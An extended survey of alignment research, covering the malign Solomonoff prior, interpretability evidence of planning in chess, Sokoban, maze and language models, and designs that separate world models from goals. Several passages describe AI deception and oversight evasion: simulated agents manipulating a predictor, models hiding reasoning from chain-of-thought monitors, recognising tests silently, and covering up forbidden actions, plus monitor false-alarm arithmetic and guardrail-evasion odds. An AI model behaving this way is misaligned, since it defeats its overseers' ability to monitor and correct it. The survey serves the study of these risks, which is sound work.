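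One reply compares the agents to an expert advising a government, who can guess how to gain the government's trust without building a copy of it. So manipulation doesn't always require a full simulation, but guessing about people is much easier for someone who lives in the same world as they do. The argument still needs an account of how the agents could learn enough about distant users to choose a useful lie.

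A time penalty weakens the attack considerably. The speed prior adds a penalty of about one bit for each doubling of running time. If a simulated universe takes 10^30 steps to produce its predictions and a direct predictor takes 10^9, the universe's penalty is about 70 bits larger, which outweighs Xu's 30 to 40 bits. The penalty gives no such protection if the best honest hypothesis also has to simulate a universe.

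A strict time limit would exclude both simulations. In the discussion of Wyeth's essay, one commenter defended Solomonoff induction with limits on program length and running time, because it still has an error bound relative to every program within those limits. Another replied that the fast programs it selected might be learned predictors with goals, which could predict well for years before making one harmful error. If so, the time limit would not solve the problem of inner optimisers.

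*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* also holds that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction. A review of Xu's essay suggests that any powerful AI could be vulnerable if it prefers simple explanations of its own observations and can reason well about which universes might contain simulations of it. Such an AI could conclude that it is probably in a simulation and try to please whoever runs it. It could do this without simulating their universe, so a limit on running time would help only if it also prevented this reasoning.

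## Looking for plans and targets inside trained networks

Arguments about what training favours can't settle whether a particular network plans. For that, someone has to look inside it. An inspector who suspects that a network is planning towards a target of its own would want to show four things:

- The network's activity reveals steps it hasn't taken yet.
- Changing that activity changes the behaviour in the way the plan predicts.
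- The network compares alternatives before it settles on one.
- The inspector can find the target and replace it with another.

To show that a network uses the future steps that can be read inside it, altering those steps must also change its behaviour, as with the board positions in Othello-GPT. To count as searching, the network must also compare alternatives, not just follow one promising line a few steps ahead. The target matters most for alignment, because someone who can read only the next ten steps of a plan knows what the system is about to do, but not what it will do if those steps no longer work.

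### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, like AlphaZero, chooses its moves with a neural network and a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the tree search. The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it turns a position into a probability for each legal move in a single pass. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. It keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and information about a move tends to be stored in the numbers for the squares the move involves, which makes the network easier to inspect.

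The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They dropped those that Leela got wrong and those that a smaller version of Leela could solve, since simple pattern recognition might be enough for the latter. This left 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the mate, its activity on h4 should matter two moves before the rook gets there.

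To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and again on a slightly altered board for which its top move was different. They then copied the activity for one square in one layer from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. To isolate differences that only the stronger network detected, they chose alterations that had a large effect on Leela but little effect on the smaller network.

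In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The altered square and the first move's landing square also matter, as expected. Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

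They also found part of the route the information takes. One attention head in layer 12, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that connection to zero, one number out of about 1.5 million, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads connect squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the researchers stopped information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the relevant piece, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer continuations. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

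Finally, a simple probe predicted the third move correctly 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't computing the move by itself.

This is strong evidence that Leela represents future moves and uses them, at least in hard tactical positions, but the selection of puzzles limits it. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original collection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

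Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several. Cruz (2025) extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves. How the network looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

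Something else in the network may override a plan that an inspector can read. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles where Leela finds the correct move and then drops it. The paper examines whether look-ahead fails in these positions or works normally without affecting the final choice, and concludes that learned priors override it. An inspector who read the winning line from the network's middle layers in such a position would predict the wrong move.

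### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving it a world model or a search procedure. DRC keeps a grid of activity that matches the board. Before every move, it passes this activity through three layers three times. It rivalled agents with explicit planners, such as MuZero.

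Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC agent for 250 million steps and then used probes to look in its network for two facts about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never". Each probe took as input the 32 numbers the network holds for one square, so it needed only 160 weights. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

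The arrows also show how a plan forms. Several routes grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. This can save a lot of computation. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 ten-step routes, but two five-step searches, one from each end, cover only 486 partial routes. In some levels, the agent first planned a short route that a wall or another box blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. In others, it changed which box would go to which target.

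Extra thinking time improves the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. With each round, the arrows matched the agent's later moves better. Among 50 versions of the agent saved early in training, those with clearer plans solved more additional levels when given the same delay. An agent that only reacted to the board would not obviously benefit from the delay.

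*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network sometimes gains this time by walking in circles at the start of a level while its plan improves, and that training rewards this behavior. The plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps in advance.

To find out whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way round. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random patterns of the same strength for comparison:

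| Layer edited | Agent takes long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

After a successful edit, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to fit the long route, so the edit seems to have changed the plan, not just the next move.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out much of the mechanism. Their DRC network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They found that 59 of these store the plan directly. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which a box will later move right. When they erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent. It fell by only 10.5 per cent when they did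 the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3 per cent when they did it to 37 of the plan channels picked at random.

The connections between channels build the plan. Some copy activity to the next square in the channel's direction. These amount to a small piece of a world model, since pushing a box to the right moves it one square to the right. Other connections let a route turn corners, but they are weaker, so the route continues straight for as long as it can. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases its last few steps, so a different route can grow in their place. Where two routes conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

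This explanation also let the researchers get the network to solve a 40 × 40 level, though it had been trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They multiplied the route-extending connections by 1.4, which kept longer routes stable.

The Sokoban work therefore gives the best evidence so far that a network can learn to plan without a built-in planner. It is less clear how the network compares plans. It abandons blocked routes, and strong routes suppress weak ones, but this competition is between parts of routes. Nobody has shown that the network scores complete plans by their expected results, as MuZero does. Bush and colleagues give only examples as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans.

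The goal is harder still to find. The network has channels that mark the target squares, but the edits changed the agent's route and not its goal. The goal of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie in the connections that start routes at those squares. There is no known place to enter a new goal, so a programmer who wanted the boxes in the corners instead would probably have to change those connections.

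DRC may also be unusually easy to interpret because its activity has the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a more ordinary image network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Redirecting a maze agent

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) comes closer to finding a target. The agent runs through mazes to reach a piece of cheese, and 11 channels in its network track where the cheese is. The researchers edited these channels to mark a different square and measured how likely the agent then was to take the path there. The normalised probability, averaged over every open square of 13 × 13 mazes, was 0.647 when they edited a single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

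Moving the cheese itself redirected the agent more reliably than either edit did. Other parts of the network must therefore also track the cheese, and they would still send the agent contrary signals after its target was edited.

It's also debatable whether the edit changed the agent's goal. The agent may still have been heading for the cheese, but with wrong information about where the cheese was. To test this, an experimenter could edit the agent to seek grapes and then move the grapes. An agent with a new goal would follow them, whereas this edit sends the agent to one fixed square. The distinction hardly matters for a taxi, whose goal is a place, but it matters a great deal for an AI system whose goal is supposed to be a kind of thing, such as human welfare.

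### Planned rhymes

In 2025 Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses rhymes in advance, even though it produces text one token at a time. The researchers used a more readable substitute for parts of the network, made up of units called features that often match recognisable concepts. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

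So experimenters could read the future word inside the network, and changing it changed the whole line. Two candidates were active at once, which suggests that the model compared them but doesn't show how it chose. The planned word is a sort of target that an experimenter can replace, but it applies to one line of verse and doesn't show what the model aims at more generally.

*What's the plan?* (2026) uses simpler tools to test the finding on many other models. It adds a pattern associated with a family of rhymes, such as "-ight", to the model's activity before the rhyme is due. This changed the rhyme in many models, and a similar method changed the models' answers to questions.

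Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reach a more sceptical conclusion. They studied three families of open models (Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3) at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe at the break between the lines could decode the coming rhyme, and was more accurate in larger models. But when they patched the activations there, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. In that model, the information that determines the rhyme moves from the first line's rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30.

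These results are compatible because adding a strong pattern shows that a model can use information at that point, while patching shows whether it normally does. An inspector who relied on probes alone would have concluded that every model in Ma and Rui's study had a plan, when only one did.

### Retargeting the search

If researchers could find a search process and its target inside an AI system, they could try to replace the target. John Wentworth proposed this in 2022 in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. His plan is to find the system's general search process and its internal concept for what people want it to pursue, then rewire the search to aim at that concept. This would deal with inner optimisers that pursue a proxy, because people would set the internal target themselves, though they would still have to choose a good one.

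The plan assumes that the system has formed a suitable concept, such as "what the user intends", and that its search can accept different targets. Wentworth expects that people would have to compose the target from the system's concepts, since it may not already exist among them. They might also have to repeat the procedure throughout training to keep a bad target from taking hold. He doesn't think the plan is robust enough for a superintelligence, because giving one a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

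*The pointer resolution problem* questions whether a network's concept of what people care about would be precise enough to serve as a target. The network may represent it only as precisely as its training task requires.

Most of the debate under Wentworth's essay was about the search and how much computation it requires. One critic pointed out that a system able to perform 10^15 operations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, so most of the skill would lie in choosing which plans to consider. If the system still mostly generates plans suited to the old target, changing how it chooses among them will achieve little. For example, if an agent considers only ten plans and all of them are ways to get cheese, a new preference for grapes will do little to help it get grapes.

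Wentworth replied that a good search can generate its own shortcuts. For example, ignoring a maze's walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps decide which paths to try first, and this works for any exit. He also described a colleague who had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas and resolved complaints from the neighbours. People can evidently apply the same general ability to very different tasks. Such a search also calls itself on smaller problems, and Wentworth would replace only the outermost target.

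The critic accepted that a system could work this way but expected real ones to depend more on habits specific to their training. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle optimize for any goal, such as having as many pawns as possible. But its rules for judging positions and its stored endgames all concern winning, so they would be useless for collecting pawns. On this view, a retargeted system would work, but much less efficiently than one trained for its new target from the start, and this inefficiency could decide the outcome if the two had to compete.

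Studies of real networks support parts of both positions. The connections that extend routes in the Sokoban agent encode how boxes move, whatever their destination. Leela's heads for knights, bishops and rooks reflect the rules of chess rather than the aim of winning. Such knowledge could serve a new target, as Wentworth expects. But no study has found a general search with a replaceable target. The maze agent could be only partly redirected, and even that may have changed only where it located the cheese. If learned priors can override look-ahead in Leela, retargeting the look-ahead would leave in place priors that still favour the old aim.

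Wentworth's plan also needs excellent tools. The critic preferred methods that still help when the tools are poor. For instance, in a debate between two AI systems, one might point out that its opponent's internal activity relates to making pathogens. A human judge could act on this without understanding the rest of the network.

### When written reasoning carries the computation

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This seems to make inspection much easier, though the text is a reliable guide to a plan only if the model uses it to reach its answer. A model may write down a method, identify a mistake in it and try another, so comparisons that are hard to demonstrate inside Leela appear in plain words. Bush and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, whose written reasoning came to include such corrections after reinforcement learning.

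Some problems force a model to write out intermediate results. Suppose a network has 100 layers, each of which can carry out one step of Rule 30. If Rule 30 has no shortcut, 1,000 steps take at least ten passes through the layers. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so the network can get a result from the top layer back to the bottom only by writing a token and reading it in again. It therefore has to write out intermediate results at least nine times, though people may not be able to understand what it writes.

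When a problem fits into a single pass, though, the model can have its answer before it writes any explanation. *What's the plan?* cites experiments in which researchers biased models towards a wrong answer and the models often wrote reasoning that rationalised it. Such a model must have been leaning towards the answer before it produced the reasons. Researchers later found the same in newer reasoning models.

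An inspector can test written reasoning the same way as internal activity, by changing it. If the inspector replaces a number halfway through a calculation and the final answer changes to match, the model was using the text to compute the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model either already had the answer or corrected the error without writing the correction down.

The range of problems that models can solve without writing out their reasoning seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Amortisation may be part of the reason, since a network that has stored more of the work in its weights needs to write out less of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical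 primer* (2026) warns more generally that some of the most useful ways of monitoring AI systems could degrade as AI develops.

### Translating activity into text

Lindsey gives this trend as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. The team had long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them down into components and describing how these interact. It now puts more effort into work that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. Anthropic also needs to investigate real incidents, including cases where models tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the model when it acted.

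One promising method is to translate a model's activity into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of the model under study. The first copy takes a list of numbers from inside the model and describes it in words. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description works as a compressed code for the activity.

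This training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The two copies could in principle converge on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader. In practice, the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested. For example, they revealed a user's occupation when the model could have inferred it from the conversation.

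Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The translations revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but didn't say so. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a separate experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translations did better than those without, and could succeed even when they couldn't see the data that had caused the misalignment.

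A second tool, the Jacobian lens, reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes there would affect later activity. The estimate is an average over many positions in a text, and some positions add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that groups similar activity and largely ignores the groups that give poor readings. It was better than the original at finding the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, although they present this as early work.

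Both tools mainly help researchers read a network's internal states. When a translation mentions a plan, researchers still need interventions to establish whether the plan controls what the model does next. A model's belief about being tested may help an investigator guess at a target, but it is not itself a target.

Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less revealing, improving, evaluating and deploying monitors that inspect a model's activity directly becomes more urgent. If harmful actions are rare, such a monitor would have to be very accurate to serve as the main safeguard. Suppose that 10 out of a million actions are harmful, and that a monitor catches 90 per cent of these and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest. It will catch nine harmful actions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 will be genuine. That would make it hard to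 decide in real time which actions to block, though an investigator who already knows that something went wrong could still learn a lot from the monitor.

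## Designs that keep the world model apart from the goal

The maze planner was easy to redirect because a programmer could change its reward function without changing anything else. A language model has no separate reward function to change, because its knowledge and its way of making decisions share the same weights. Some researchers therefore want to design AI systems that keep their predictions separate from their goals, or systems that only predict.

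Thane Ruthenis would build a world model with no agent attached. Yann LeCun would give a planner a separate module that scores outcomes. Yoshua Bengio would build a predictor that answers questions and judges whether other systems' actions are safe. David Dalrymple would let an AI system act only if it comes with a proof that its actions are safe according to a model of the world.

### Reading the world model first

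Ruthenis argued in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that people could align an AI system if they could read and edit its world model, even if they couldn't read its plans and goals. They could find a concept in the world model, such as "what the user means", and train the system to pursue it. This would largely solve the pointers problem and provide a target for retargeting the search. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy on it, which would discard any bad goals along with the old policy.

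Ruthenis expects the world model to be the easiest part to read, because many other parts have to use it. A planner may need any fact about the world and must be able to look up every fact in the same way, so the facts should share a format. Someone who worked out the format could decode the whole model at once. By contrast, a rule of thumb needs only a predictable input and output, so its inner workings can be messy.

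The essay cites evidence that language models don't yet work like this. Researchers edited one so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. Ruthenis suspects that the tools miss some of the structure, and that only more capable systems need a unified world model.

A commenter objected that a model might contain several rough matches for a human concept, and that its training determines which concepts it leaves out. Designers would therefore have to influence how the model forms, as well as read it afterwards. Ruthenis's later plan would give them that influence.

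### A world model with no agent attached

In *Research Agenda* (September 2025), Ruthenis proposes a process that takes in data and produces a world model written in symbols, like a very large computer program. People would study the model to learn, for example, how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence, but nothing would use it to choose actions. Ruthenis compares reading the model to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

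The argument that such a model is possible starts from compression. Suppose a data set describes ten oaks at 100 bits each, and 60 of those bits are the same for every oak. Listing the trees separately takes 1,000 bits. Storing the shared 60 bits once, plus 40 for each tree, takes 460 bits. A compressor that did this at every level would produce a hierarchy of concepts, with each piece of information stored only once.

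Ruthenis would make the result readable by measuring its length in a language people already know, such as Python. If another language suited the world better, the compressor would first have to define that language in Python. The shortest definition should be a chain of simple steps, which people could follow. A neural network would be a long definition, because each of its weights would add to the length.

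Readers questioned several of these steps. One pointed out that some Python programs are very hard to understand, and that shorter ones can be worse. Logic written using only the Sheffer stroke is similarly hard to read. Ruthenis hopes that our universe doesn't require such programs, since people manage to understand so much of it in small steps. Another reader doubted that people can read even their own world models. For example, speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state. This reader guessed, with great uncertainty, that a readable version of a future "GPT-10" would be only about as useful as GPT-6.

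A third objection was that if the basic laws of physics are simple, the shortest description of the world is those laws plus its starting state, which includes no concepts such as trees or cities. Ruthenis largely conceded this, then suggested that predicting further ahead requires specifying the starting state to ever more decimal places, so a description of later large-scale events might be shorter. Ruthenis called this reasoning "pretty raw". A limit on computation seems a better reason to expect high-level concepts, since it rules out simulating every particle, but a model that runs fast isn't necessarily one that people can read.

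### Concepts that carry over between minds

The agenda relies on Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis that very different minds tend to arrive at many of the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove under what conditions one agent's concept must be translatable into another's.

Take two observations, X1 and X2, and a latent variable Λ that an agent uses to explain them. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

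- Mediation: once Λ is known, X1 reveals nothing more about X2, so P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X1) = H(Λ | X2) = 0.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can measure it in either of two distant parts of the gas, and the parts have nothing else in common.

Suppose Alice and Bob predict the same observations with different models, and each has a latent variable that satisfies mediation. If Alice's variable is natural, Bob's always determines it:

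H(Λ(Alice) | Λ(Bob)) = 0.

This is because Bob's variable must capture everything X1 and X2 share, and redundancy makes Alice's variable part of what they share. Redundancy is also necessary to guarantee a translation. Bob could use X1 or X2 alone as his latent variable, so Alice's variable must be computable from each. The result holds approximately when the conditions do.

Many useful variables aren't natural latents. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the bias explains everything the batches have in common, but it can't be determined exactly from either one. The same side usually comes up more often in both batches, but knowing which side it is doesn't explain all of the similarity. Wentworth and Lorell note that some sets of observations have no natural latent, even approximately.

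The theorem guarantees that Bob's model contains the information in Alice's concept, but it doesn't show where in a network to look or how much computation the translation would take. It also assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions and divide the world into the same observations, which may not hold for people and a much more capable AI system. Neural networks often develop similar representations, but critics note that they learn from the same kinds of photographs, text and code, all made by people.

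Wentworth and Lorell have also used a weaker definition, which replaces redundancy with the condition that, once either observation is known, the other reveals nothing more about the latent. A latent that meets this definition is called stochastic. It can include random noise, so the observations need not determine it exactly. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they tried to prove that whenever a latent approximately meets the weaker definition, another latent meets the stricter one with a comparable error. For example, room temperature might explain both a foggy mirror and goose pimples, although neither reveals the exact temperature. The stricter latent would be whether the room is above or below a certain temperature. One step of the proof was wrong, and they published a new proof in August 2026, a year after the first.

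### The three subproblems

Ruthenis divides the task of building the model into three parts. One is abstraction-learning, which means finding the high-level concepts in a given set of variables. For every subset of the variables, the method in *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1* puts the information that all members share into a new variable and removes it from the levels below. For a toy shop's stock list, the top variable might hold what is true of every product, the next what is true of every toy, and the next what is true of every toy car.

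Checking every subset is impractical, because 20 variables have about a million subsets and 100 have about 10^30. The method also needs variables for facts about a whole that no single part reveals. For example, you can't tell whether two random bits match by looking at only one of them. Storing that fact along with both bits uses three bits where two would do, so the description is no longer the shortest. Ruthenis admits that this is a major inconvenience and has only a tentative idea for fixing it, but still rates this subproblem as highly tractable.

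*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) offers some support. It proves that an existing algorithm can recover a high-level causal model from low-level measurements without anyone proposing the model first. The proof assumes that many of the low-level variables play similar roles, as genes and neurons often do. The tests used simulated systems and a network that does arithmetic.

The second subproblem, which Ruthenis calls truesight, is to recognise a familiar thing in a new form. A glider in the Game of Life moves from cell to cell, so no fixed set of cells makes it up. A newspaper's front page describes different events every day. Ruthenis proposes that the system try different transformations of the data until a concept it has already learned appears, but hasn't yet turned this into mathematics.

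*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* explains why these two problems can't be solved one after the other. Learning a concept takes many examples of the same thing, and collecting them requires truesight, which in turn requires concepts that the system has already learned. The third subproblem, dataset-assembly, is to find groups of data from which a new concept can be learned. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas about it in 2025.

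Ruthenis has since put the chance of completing the necessary theory at 50 per cent by the end of 2027 and 80 per cent by the end of 2028. Making the method fast enough to run comes later, and Ruthenis thinks it could require an insight as important as deep learning.

### Whether the agenda is feasible, and whether it is safe

A commenter on *Research Agenda* argued that it needs a revolution in program induction, which means finding programs that explain data. Researchers in that field have worked with hierarchies of concepts for decades and already use neural networks to guide their searches, so it isn't clear what Ruthenis would do better. Ruthenis replied that tools from another field can make a hard problem easy, as when cars let people travel at 120 kilometres per hour without breeding faster horses. This explains why a new approach might work but isn't evidence that Ruthenis's approach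 will.

Existing systems can write readable models of small worlds. Khan, Prasad and colleagues note in *One Life to Learn* (2025) that earlier work mostly dealt with simple, largely deterministic environments and plenty of data. They tackle a more random environment with few chances to explore. In 2026, a pair of AI agents, one playing and one writing the model as code, solved 20 of 25 games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players start without knowing the rules or the goal. This is progress, but the rules of a game are far shorter than a description of biology or an economy.

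Steven Byrnes doubted that a good world model can form without an agent. He argued that there is always more to learn, even about the wrinkles in shirts, and that only something with wants of its own has a reason to study one question and ignore another. Ruthenis answered that people could provide that direction by choosing the data and then combining the model's concepts themselves. Another critic suggested spending a few months on the final goal, such as enhancing intelligence, before building a machine to help with it. Ruthenis replied that general methods often overtake specialised ones, as language models did in much of language processing.

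The safety objections are harder to answer. An accurate model of the world has to predict people and other agents, some of which might try to influence whoever is running the model, as in the malign-prior argument. Ruthenis would leave agents out of the data where possible, since a model of biology may be enough for medical research. Ruthenis would also have the model predict people's behaviour from general concepts, without simulating their thoughts in detail. The critic replied that human choices affect nearly all recorded data, including which experiments scientists run, so removing every trace of agents could make the model unreliable.

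Someone could also connect the finished model to a planner. A commenter pointed out that companies soon used reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. Ruthenis agreed that a powerful compression method would be dangerous to publish, and plans to share such details only with trusted people. The commenter said the founders of today's AI companies would probably have promised something similar.

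### LeCun's cost module

LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an agent with a world model that predicts the results of actions and a cost module that scores them. One part of the cost module, the intrinsic cost, is built in and never changes. It might penalise damage to the robot or harm to people. The other part, the critic, learns to estimate future intrinsic cost. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, so designers can in principle write and inspect its goal.

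Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025) tested part of this design. It learned to predict video by training on more than a million hours of recordings, and then learned the effects of actions from about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. An operator sets the goal by supplying a picture of the desired result. The system searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the picture, carries out the first action and then plans again. It was tested on robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, with a series of pictures as intermediate goals. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent.

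People can easily read a picture of the goal, but the system measures closeness to it in its own learned representation. If that representation ignored whether the cup was full, a plan that spilled the coffee would score as well as one that didn't. So the goal depends partly on the world model, even though it comes from outside the model.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues proposed a design called Scientist AI in the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One component would learn to produce theories that explain its data and to give each theory the probability that the evidence supports. A second would answer questions by averaging over the theories. The system would have no goal in the world, and people would check its theories and probabilities.

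It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent, by estimating

P(harm | action) = Σ P(theory | data) · P(harm | action, theory)

and blocking the action if the result is too high. Suppose one theory has a probability of 90 per cent and predicts harm with a probability of 0.1 per cent, while another has a probability of 10 per cent and predicts harm with a probability of 30 per cent. The total is 3.1 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would block the action, although the likelier theory considers it safe. In 2024 Bengio and colleagues derived more cautious bounds that rely on the worst of the plausible theories. They tried these out on a toy gambling problem in which a wrong choice could cause an explosion. Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the design.

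A predictor can become part of an agent without changing. If someone asks it which of 1,000 actions is most likely to double a company's profits, carries out the answer and repeats this every day, the person and the predictor together form a planner whose goal comes from the question. Using the predictor only to check an agent's proposed actions for harm avoids this, but someone still has to define harm, and the agent keeps its own goal. If this guardrail wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000, and its errors are independent, an agent that tries 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

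Predictions can also affect what they predict. Suppose depositors will empty a bank if a trusted predictor puts the chance of a run at 95 per cent, but will stay calm if it puts the chance at 5 per cent. Either answer would be accurate, so training on accuracy doesn't favour the harmless one. One remedy is to train the predictor only on cases where nobody saw its answer, so that it learns to predict what would happen without its influence.

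In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis had raised a further worry about systems that answer questions. Such a system has to model the world, find the relevant part of the model and explain it to people. The last two steps might require a general search procedure, and training might direct that procedure toward convincing people instead of informing them. Bengio and colleagues aim to prevent this by rewarding correct probabilities instead of people's approval. That removes one obvious incentive to persuade, but it doesn't prove that a trained network contains no search procedure directed at some other goal.

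### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or at least that the probability of a violation is below some limit. The system that chooses the actions can be a neural network that people can't interpret, because they check the other parts instead. The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme, initially led by Dalrymple, to develop the idea for uses such as managing power grids.

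Suppose a warehouse robot moves at 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 4 / 4 = 1 metre.

A verifier can prove that the robot never hits anyone standing still if it always brakes at a distance of 2 metres. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, which gives a stopping distance of 4 metres. The proof would still be valid, but the robot would hit someone because the model left out wet floors. With a model that covers the whole range of floors, the robot would have to brake at 4 metres, which is safer but slower.

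Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that this problem rules out strong guarantees against the threats that matter most. To prove that a new molecule is harmless to people, for example, someone would need a model of the human body far more detailed than any that exists. Defenders of the approach reply that proofs can cover narrower things, such as software, and that a model can include estimates of its own uncertainty. Both points seem right, and they suggest proofs will be most useful in areas engineers already understand well.

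| Design | What the system learns | Where the goal is | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone world model | a symbolic model of the world | with the people who use it | the model itself |
| LeCun's architecture | a world model and a critic | mainly in the intrinsic cost | the intrinsic cost |
| Scientist AI | theories and their probabilities | in the questions, or in the agent it guards | theories and estimates of harm |
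| Guaranteed safe AI | a policy, and perhaps part of the world model | in the policy, within limits | the model, the specification and the proof |

### Does the separate goal stay in charge?

Even a goal that people can read may not determine what the system does. LeCun's agent can look only a few steps ahead, so it relies on the critic to estimate all later costs. Suppose plan A has a predicted intrinsic cost of 2 during those steps and plan B has a cost of 4. If the critic estimates later costs of 6 for A and 3 for B, the totals are 8 and 7, so the critic's learned estimate leads the agent to choose B. If that estimate is wrong or, like the maze planner's stored values, out of date, the agent will pursue something other than what its designers wrote. Byrnes has criticised LeCun's design partly for this reason, and also because nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would reliably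 make an agent care about people.

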